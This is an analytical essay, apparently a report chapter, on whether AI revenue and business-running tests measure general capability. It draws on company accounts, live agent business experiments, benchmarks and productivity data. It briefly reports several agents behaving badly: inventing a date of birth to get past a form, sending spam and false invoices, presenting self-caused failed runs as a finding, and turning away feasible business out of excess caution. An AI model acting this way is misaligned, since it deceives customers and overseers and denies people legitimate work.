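Most of Anthropic's net loss was an accounting charge, recorded because its convertible notes had become more valuable. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender can exchange a $100 note for ten shares. If the share price rises from $10 to $25, the note is worth $250, and under some accounting rules the company records a $150 loss without paying anyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported a similar pattern for the first nine months of the year, when an accounting adjustment made up $94 billion of a $104 billion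 net loss.

The operating loss is more closely related to the business, but it does not measure AI ability either. It includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Competition and scarcity both affected Anthropic's result. Price cuts on new model versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used the models much more. Anthropic also needed more computing than it had reserved. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reported a $5 billion charge for hardware it had to buy at a premium. Some of the money customers paid for AI therefore went to the owners of scarce computers.

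Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, although it had released new versions of its models. The loss does not suggest that Claude had become less capable. The reported $100 billion profit criterion in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would also have been an unreliable measure of capability, and someone would have had to choose which kind of profit to count.

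Revenue is better evidence that the models are useful, since customers spent 12 times as much on them as a year earlier. But it does not show how many kinds of work the models can do, or whether an AI could run a business without people.

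## Deployment friction: why a capable system may earn little

Deployment friction can keep a capable agent from earning much. In a comparison with people, it matters only where it hinders the agent more than it would a human newcomer, meaning someone who starts the same business or job without customers, a reputation or inside knowledge.

| Obstacle | For an agent | For a human newcomer |
|---|---|---|
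| Legal identity and bank accounts | Someone else has to open the account | Forms and an identity check |
| Platform terms and bot detection | Many websites block it | Usually gets through in seconds |
| Liability and licensing | Nobody can license or sue it | Can be sued, and can qualify after training |
| Customers' trust | No reviews, and some customers may distrust AI | No reviews |
| Company knowledge | Sees only the files and systems it has access to | Can also ask colleagues |
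| Slow reorganisation of work | Employers have to redesign jobs and checks | Fits into a job that already exists |

### Obstacles that people face too

Legal identity is the clearest obstacle to earning that is separate from capability. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* follows a business run by an AI called Tally, which has $100, 60 days and a target of $10,000 in revenue. A human opened the accounts that an AI legally cannot open and gave it a prepaid card. Suleyman's test allows the same help, so a bank's refusal to deal with an AI cannot explain a failure under his rules.

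Even when an agent has an account, a payment can fail for several reasons. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried to pay people to test its app, the bank's broken card system stopped it. According to Bottleneck Labs, the agent then tried a prepaid card, but its login had expired. It logged back in with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. Next it tried a bank transfer, which needed a password that Bottleneck Labs had not given it. Only the wrong email address was clearly the agent's own mistake, since the broken card system and the missing password would have stopped a person too.

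Bot detection is different because it is meant to let people in and keep programs out. The founder of the patient support group had given the agent permission to advertise there, but a bot check blocked it, so he posted about the app himself. Not every block targets programs. Email providers stopped Qwen, one of the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' later test, for sending too many messages, and they would probably have stopped a person who did the same.

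Licensing matters little when an AI agent is compared with an untrained person, since neither may prescribe drugs, but it matters when the agent is compared with a doctor. A person can qualify after years of study, while an AI that passed every exam still usually could not hold the licence. Liability also limits how much a doctor can hand over to an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cite an American survey in which about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on diagnoses in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. They expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to prevent most irresponsible use.

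Distrust of AI is hard to detect from sales alone. Tally's website, which openly says that an AI runs it, had 24 visitors on its second day and sold nothing. Faisal puts the purchase rate for a typical human-run business at about 4% of clicks on its advertisements. At that rate, the chance of no sale among 24 visitors is

0.96^24 ≈ 0.38

or 38%, so the result says almost nothing about distrust. Tally also found another AI business that sold similar products and still reported no revenue after about 200 days. That is more worrying, but it could just as easily mean that few people want to buy a guide to running an AI agent, which is what Tally sells for $39.

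A new bookkeeper doesn't know which customers always pay late, but she can ask the person at the next desk. An agent may not have access to the emails that contain the answer. That is deployment friction, whereas forgetting emails it has already read is a limit of its ability. Tally's only memory between sessions is a set of text files, and when it checked the 218 lines, two places were wrong.

Giving an agent access can be expensive. In Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, three Federal Reserve economists distinguish the fixed cost of connecting AI to a company's systems from the cost of each use. Suppose the connection costs $40,000 and the AI then saves $4 on every invoice. The time needed to recover the money is

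$40,000 / ($4 × invoices per year)

A company with 1,000 invoices a year would need ten years, and one with 100,000 would need about five weeks, even though the AI works equally well at both. This may be one reason larger American firms are generally more likely to report using AI, a pattern Soto and colleagues found in Census Bureau data.

Reorganisation is probably the obstacle that takes longest to overcome. An insurer that lets an AI assess claims has to decide who checks the results, who answers customers' complaints and what its current assessors will do. Hiring a human assessor avoids most of this because the job already exists. However, slow reorganisation cannot explain why agents lost money in new online businesses, which had no existing procedures to change.

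### Should potential count, or only deployment?

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that AGI should be defined by what a system could do. If researchers show that it can perform the required tasks well enough, it is AGI, whether or not anyone uses it. Nilsson had made the same choice when he relaxed his employment test to count any job that people could automate.

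Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should not require deployment, because a capable system may fail to produce economic value for legal, ethical or social reasons. Suppose one country lets an AI approve building plans and its neighbour requires a human engineer. The same model would earn fees in the first country and nothing in the second, but it would be odd to call it AGI in only one of them. Requiring deployment also raises a safety problem, because the definition would give an answer only after the system was in use, whereas Morris and colleagues want researchers to test dangerous abilities in a closed environment.

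Tests that are tidier than real work can easily exaggerate an AI's potential, so Morris and colleagues also ask for realistic tasks that people value. They rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as "Expert" in theory but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the instructions that produced its best results. A developer that cites an AI's potential should have to show that ordinary users can get that performance from it.

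The opposing view is that getting round ordinary obstacles is part of competence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose definition Morris and colleagues discuss, requires an AGI to have human-level resourcefulness as well as reliability. Businesses have to deal with lost passwords, closed accounts and suppliers who don't reply. A shopkeeper with good plans who gave up at the first of these problems would still be bad at the job.

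Two hypothetical agents show where these views differ. Each has $1,000 and a good plan for translating restaurant menus. A bank refuses to open an account for the first agent. The agent tells its owner exactly what it needs, but the experiment's rules forbid the owner to help, so the business never opens. The second agent's owner is willing to sign the form for a bank account, but the agent never asks for one and spends the month improving its website.

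The barred agent's failure is not evidence of low ability, since no amount of skill would have let it open the account legally. A strict test of results would wrongly treat this failure as a lack of ability, while a test of potential would not. Under either test, however, failure counts against the silent agent, which never asked for help. Morris and colleagues themselves include knowing when to ask for help among the abilities a general system needs.

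Something like the silent agent already exists. *AI Startup Race Week 1 Results* describes seven agents that each received $100 to start a software business. One wrote 412 blog posts but sent its help requests to the wrong file for 28 sessions. Another declared itself ready to launch, then waited for permission. Help was available to both, so the owner's rules did not hold them back. Together the seven agents spent $70 in the first week and earned nothing.

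A test should not reward an agent for lying to get past an obstacle. In Andon Labs' live test, one model invented a date of birth where another refused to. A fair rule is to count an obstacle against an agent only if a person with the same tools and permissions could have got past it honestly.

### Why effects can take decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four stages in how AI changes an economy. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use those products, and the technology spreads through the economy as organisations adapt to it. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades, even if the models keep improving fast.

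They warn that making a capability available is not the same as getting people to use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then introduced automatic model selection, and use of reasoning models rose sharply. This supports their distinction, but it also shows that a product change can remove some delays very quickly.

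Other delays lie outside the product. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs but clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes d years, trials take t years, and AI makes discovery s times as fast, the total time is

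d/s + t

If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4. Even instant discovery would leave the eight years of trials. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask how trials could become faster too.

A smaller version of the same problem occurs inside companies. Soto and colleagues point out that a 10% improvement on one task need not make the firm 10% more productive. If programmers write code faster but reviewers do not speed up, unreviewed code piles up. The occupational tests showed a similar gap between doing parts of a job and finishing it.

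If this account is right, a capable AI can still have small economic effects. An AI with little ability would have small effects too, so total output alone is not enough to judge how capable AI is.

### What American data show

AI has so far affected American output mainly by raising demand, through higher share prices and spending on data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former head of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the effect using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By his estimate, building and equipping data centres had alone raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres had risen to 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumed that 75% of the extra money went on imports, which do not add to American output. The remaining quarter is roughly 0.3% of GDP. The estimate rises to about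 0.6% when it includes the extra spending encouraged by the stock market boom that accompanied the construction.

Neither figure measures what AI can do. Furman left out any productivity gains, so the 0.3% would be the same even if nobody used the new computers. He sees some signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large".

In July 2026 he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Output per hour grew an average of 2.1% a year over that period, or roughly 14% altogether, so AI would account for about one-thirtieth of the growth.

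Some economists are more optimistic. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the United States was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, productivity first stagnates or falls while companies spend time and money learning to use a technology, then rises once they have reorganised.

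Two findings make it doubtful that AI caused the recent rise in productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, concluded that the rise probably reflects causes that were already at work before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* found that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity, where gains from better technology should appear, grew by just 0.07%. Total factor productivity growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the effect of more labour and equipment, and CSIS's version also removes the effect of using them more intensively.

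Official figures can miss real gains, however. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the estimate. If a law firm uses AI to draft twice as many contracts at half the price, its revenue stays the same, and a statistician who did not adjust correctly for the lower price would record no growth. Soto and colleagues also found that productivity has grown faster in industries more exposed to AI, such as finance and information. But this pattern has been fairly steady over time, so it is weak evidence of a recent effect from AI.

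Friction plays a larger role in the adoption figures. Carollo and colleagues found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms still used it lightly or not at all. In the Yicai interview, Furman said that perhaps 10% of companies have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot. Others, he said, have become less productive for now because they hired people to explore the technology before it produced anything, and most have not used it on a large scale.

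Average productivity can hide large gains at some firms. Suppose 10% of firms become 20% more productive, 20% become 5% less productive, and the other 70% don't change. If all firms are the same size, average productivity rises by only 1%. Since the unsuccessful firms can buy the same models as the successful ones, the models' ability is probably not the only thing holding them back. But the successful firms may also do more of the work that AI does best, such as programming, and a roofing company could not get the same result just by copying their methods.

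### Could capable agents shorten the delay?

Kapoor and colleagues describe an opposing view, common among the heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks. A more modest version is that an agent could help with its own deployment without being superintelligent. It can read a company's manuals, write the software that connects it to the accounts and answer the staff's questions, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that installed them. An agent that works through the screen, as GPT-6 Astra does, may not need a special connection.

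In the invoice example, an agent that cut the connection cost from $40,000 to $2,000 would let the small company recover its money in six months instead of ten years. Founders could also build new companies around agents and take customers from firms that reorganise slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many barriers are external, so a better model cannot remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious disadvantages of not modernising. They also note that OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, and take this as a sign that AI companies are accepting the need for slow, practical work. That evidence is weaker than the air traffic example, because much of what those engineers do is software work, which agents are learning to do.

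Part of the dispute concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, treats it as central. Narayanan and Kapoor think the external limits would remain even if AI achieved it, but they concede that their thesis would then be more likely to be wrong. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues reported that in their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

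According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan also said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Astra comes close to this, but its successor still asked for human help when it ran small businesses.

Furman's preferred forecast is that growth in output per hour will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, while some people in Silicon Valley imagine 10%. After ten years, output per hour would be 28% higher at his rate and about 160% higher at theirs.

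Agents will probably shorten some delays much more than others. They can already do some of the work of connecting software and training staff, and they are likely to get better at it. But changing a licensing law takes a political decision, and using a more capable AI to design a drug doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

### An experiment with and without a signatory

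Researchers could measure part of the friction directly by testing the same agent with and without a signatory. The signatory would register the company, open accounts and accept websites' terms but, as in the rules proposed earlier for Suleyman's test, would make no business decisions. Researchers could then compare both results with those of human novices who have the same money, tools and deadline.

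An agent that never asks for help would do equally badly with or without a signatory, so researchers using that design might wrongly conclude that friction hardly matters. They therefore also need a group of agents for which the signatory opens everything in advance. The table gives invented results for businesses that each start with $1,000.

| Who runs the business | Average final balance |
|---|---|
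| Agent with no signatory | $880 |
| Agent with a signatory who acts only when asked | $900 |
| Agent with all accounts opened in advance | $1,050 |
| Human novice | $1,100 |

Opening the accounts in advance is worth $170 to the agent, which is the cost of the legal friction. Having a signatory on request is worth only $20, so the agent loses the other $150 by asking too late, badly or not at all. Under the rule proposed earlier, the $150 counts against the agent but the $20 does not. The remaining $50 gap between the best-equipped agents and the novices includes the effects of bot checks and customers' distrust, as well as any difference in business skill.

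Researchers could measure distrust separately by showing a randomly chosen half of the visitors to the agent's shop a notice that an AI runs it. If fewer of those visitors buy than of the others, the notice is the likely reason.

The experiment would need many businesses, because luck affects each one. If final balances within a group typically vary by $300 around their average, the typical chance difference between two groups of n businesses is

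$300 × √(2/n)

With ten businesses in each group, this is about $134, almost as large as the $150 effect. With 100, it falls to about $42. Four groups of 100 would need $400,000 in starting capital, less than the $500,000 needed for five runs of Suleyman's test.

Researchers would also have to decide whether the novices may use AI. Morris and colleagues leave this question open for AGI tests, but suggest a comparison that matches how people work. Many new founders now ask a chatbot for advice, so novices without one would be less realistic. If the novices could use AI, the test would compare an agent working alone with a beginner using the same model.

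Existing live tests cover only part of this design. Tally's owner opened its accounts in advance, as Andon Labs did for its 15 businesses, but neither ran the same agent without that help. Tally is also a single business, and it would have to sell 257 copies of its $39 guide to reach its target. If it falls short, nobody will be able to tell how much of the shortfall came from friction.

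## General capability: does the better earner have the broader mind?

Even without luck or friction, a profit would show only that a system can do what that business requires. A narrow system might earn a great deal while a very capable one earns nothing.

### A rich program that can do nothing else

A program can earn money without being generally capable. One that buys a share on whichever of two stock exchanges is cheaper and immediately sells it on the other could multiply its capital for years without human help, yet be unable to write an email. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives the similar example of AlphaGo, which played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else.

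Suleyman's test excludes the trading program by requiring the money to come from selling goods, which its defenders can argue takes many different skills. This requirement helps only somewhat, because ordinary programs can also earn more than language models in tests of running a business. In CEO-Bench, agents have 34 tools for everything from pricing to negotiating with large clients, and a program of fixed rules still earned more than every language model. The best strategy that Pan and colleagues designed for Business Arena is also an ordinary program. It estimates the demand for products, updates the estimates as sales come in, and uses them to set prices, advertising and orders. It earned more than any model's average, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as booking an appointment.

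Both programs benefited from designers who knew the simulator. An organiser could remove that advantage by keeping the type of business secret until the test begins, as Ng proposed for jobs. If the organiser drew five businesses from a list of 20, a program built for one business on the list would have only a one-in-four chance of being tested on it, and even then it would fail the other four. A system that made money in all five would have to be fairly general. However, most of the evidence for that would come from the variety of businesses, so a modest profit in each would be more informative than a tenfold return in one.

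### An able scientist with a failing shop

The opposite case is a biochemist who designs vaccines and speaks three languages. She opens a toy shop, orders far too much stock, forgets to pay her suppliers and closes within a year. Nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence, so success in business is not necessary for it either.

The defender's best reply is to ask what she could learn to do. After a year of working for a good shopkeeper, she could probably run a decent shop herself. MIRI made a similar point about vocational exams, which few people could pass today but many could pass after training. On this view, failing at the first attempt is weak evidence of low ability, but failing to improve after plenty of practice is much stronger.

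This reply needs a limit when applied to AI, because a developer can always say its system would have learned with more practice. If the developer retrains a model on a million shops' records, the new model's success shows that the training works, but not that the old model could have learned the trade by itself. A fairer test would give an unchanged model five shops in a row, let it keep its own notes, and compare the fifth result with the first.

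Some models can correct their mistakes within a single run. In one run of Business Arena, GPT-5.5 had run out of cash by day 19, with about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped the program it had written to run the shop, sold off the slow-selling products, paused its advertising and wrote a new program with safer prices. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy until late in CEO-Bench's 500 days, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 became more passive once it had built up some cash. These are signs of learning, but they do not show whether a model would run its next business better.

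### What a valid measure has to show

An economic test of general capability should rank AI systems in roughly the same order as other broad tests do. Its results should not depend much on the size of the stake, the demand for one product or the agent's willingness to lie. Psychologists call these two requirements convergent and discriminant validity.

Agreement between tests is also close to what psychologists mean by general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities someone has. For example, people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well at mental arithmetic. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI by treating 39 models as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

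A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of AI benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two came from different categories, such as maths and coding. Because of this agreement, it built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks into one score.

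Epoch AI offers two explanations for the agreement. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability helps with everything, so a model that improves at mathematics should also improve at running a shop. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. If so, a high general score would be weak evidence of a skill that nobody had trained.

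Some evidence favours the contingent explanation. After accounting for general capability, Epoch AI found a weaker second pattern, in which some models were good at agent tasks but worse at vision and maths. Most of these were versions of Claude, whose developer had concentrated on coding agents. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the maths version of the index but 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If a model's ability can differ even between maths and programming, it could differ more between those subjects and selling.

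### Do the rankings agree?

The table compares six leading models of 2026 on the ECI and on Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending machine business.

| Model | Place on the ECI among the six | Place on Vending-Bench 2 among the six | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 3 | $9,628 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 (tied) | 1 | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 (tied) | 5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 4 | $9,619 |
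| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 (tied) | 2 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 (tied) | 6 | $8,018 |

The ECI rankings come from reports with different dates. Lee gives Astra a score of 166 and Sol 162. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives Opus 4.6 a score of 156, and the technology site Tech Jack Solutions reported the same score for Opus 4.7 in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Opus 5.5 level with Astra in October. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top by November.

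The rank correlation between the two tests for these six models is about 0.26, or 0.38 if Opus 4.7 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on the ECI. Shuffling one of the rankings at random would produce a correlation of at least 0.26 one time in three. Noise also affects the order on Vending-Bench 2, where only about $1,700 separates second place from fifth and Andon Labs gives margins of $1,181 for Opus 4.7 and $1,338 for Sol.

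Adding older models would almost certainly raise the correlation. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the best Vending-Bench 2 balances have also risen steadily. Most models from 2024 would therefore rank below most models from 2026 on both tests. Both tests show that AI has improved, but their results could still differ on which of today's models is best.

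Business tests do not always rank models in the same order. MindStudio's *What Is the Vending Bench?* reports that Opus 4.7 ran a vending machine better than the newer Opus 4.8 did. In CEO-Bench, however, Opus 4.8 made money in its best run, while Opus 4.7 never did. Chen and colleagues observed that Opus 4.7 cut its spending early to preserve cash. That may suit a vending machine better than a software company, which has to buy advertising to find customers.

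Chance does not fully explain such disagreements. Pan and colleagues compared one half of their Business Arena runs with the other and found a rank correlation of about 0.90, so the test ranks models in much the same order each time. Yet its winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did poorly in YC-Bench, so the two simulators probably reward different skills.

Models rank differently on occupational tasks than on Vending-Bench 2. GPT-6 Astra earned 61% more than GPT-5.6 Sol on Vending-Bench 2, but Artificial Analysis ranked Astra below Sol on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Opus 4.8 completed more freelance projects than GPT-5.5 in the Remote Labor Index, but GPT-5.5 was ninth on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard and Opus 4.8 was not in the top ten.

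There is only weak evidence that the live test agrees better with professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, as it did in MMM-Bench. But Astra won MMM-Bench without selling anything, and two unrelated rankings of three models have the same winner one time in three.

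Epoch AI suggested testing the deep explanation with an unusual benchmark that developers had not trained for. A live business test would be a good candidate if it included enough models. When two tests of n models are unrelated, the typical size of the correlation that arises by chance is

1 / √(n − 1)

This is 0.71 for three models and 0.45 for six. Reducing it to 0.2 takes 26 models. If each model ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, they would need $130,000 in capital. At MMM-Bench's average loss of $183 per business, they would lose about $24,000 of that, and computing would cost extra.

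A ranking by profit can also mislead an employer who cares about a specific ability, such as customer service. In Business Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most money but turned only 57% of customers' enquiries into sales and left many unanswered or incomplete. Opus 4.8 converted 84% but made far less money.

### A famous proof and 15 losing businesses

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Less than six weeks later, three of the best public models started 15 small businesses and lost money on all of them.

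The contrast is partly between different models. The business tests used models that anyone could buy, whereas the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released earlier in October came from what its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an internal frontier model. The amount of computing can also differ greatly. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's September result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

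GPT-5.6 Sol allows a fairer comparison because the same public model has done both kinds of work. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture after OpenAI told it not to give up. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any one link is cut, it has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Sol also multiplied its money by 14 in a simulated online shop, but it earned nothing when it took over a real iPhone app. It can clearly reason about prices and stock, so its failure in the real business must have other causes.

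Mathematicians and shopkeepers also count failures differently. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them, or 9.3%. The failures cost only computing, and few people remember them. A failed business loses real money and lowers the model's published average. If each MMM-Bench business had also had a 9.3% chance of making a profit, the chance that all 15 would lose money would be

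0.907^15 ≈ 0.23

or 23%. Fifteen losses therefore do not show that AI succeeds less often in business than in research mathematics. The tasks are not equally hard, of course. The mathematical problems had defeated experts, while many ordinary people run profitable shops.

### Which explanations concern capability?

One explanation is that a computer can check a proof quickly. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step. A model can use such software to find an error, correct it and try again within minutes. A shop's profit is also easy to verify, but it arrives late and does not show which decision caused it.

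Models show a similar difference in office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The best models met 65% of the standards for a human employee, and the work on every task would still have needed revision. Most jobs involve some work that can't be checked quickly and reliably, so this weakness concerns general capability.

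Training on short tasks may be one cause of the gap. Chen and colleagues note that agents do well at tasks with a clear goal and quick feedback, which are also the easiest tasks for developers to score automatically. The best agents can run a simulated vending machine for a year without breaking down, so length alone is not the problem. Even if training explains the gap, the agents still lack the capability, just as a doctor who has never trained in surgery lacks the ability to operate.

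Poor judgement of demand bears most directly on capability. According to Andon Labs' figures, ten of the 15 businesses sold nothing. Gemini 4 Neon lost $1,017 on four businesses that had no paying customers. In mathematics, people had already chosen the problems, and some were waiting for an answer to a conjecture that has been open since 1991. People also helped after the proof was finished. OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. In MMM-Bench, the models had to find an idea, make the product and persuade strangers to buy it.

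However, the sales figures do not show how much of the failure came from bad ideas and how much from poor marketing. Researchers could separate the two by asking experienced shopkeepers to rate the ideas before the test, or by having a human marketer promote a model's product.

Caution is harder to classify. An honest shopkeeper would also refuse to enter a false date of birth, so Fable 5.2's refusal to do so is not evidence of low ability. But GPT-6.2 Astra misjudged the 24-hour delivery rule when it turned away business involving a Santa actor who, Faisal reports, was available in time.

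Caution also cannot explain most of the losses. Neon was the most willing of the three models to go ahead without help, and it lost the most. The agents that sent spam and false invoices in Bottleneck Labs' test were not cautious, and they earned nothing from customers either. Running the same model with and without an instruction to spend at least half its stake would show how much reluctance to spend affects the result.

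Of these explanations, only the short length of the test is unrelated to the models' capability. In a six-month test, a model that could learn the trade would lose less each month and perhaps begin to make a profit. If a model's losses stayed the same while human beginners improved, the short deadline would no longer be a good explanation for those losses.
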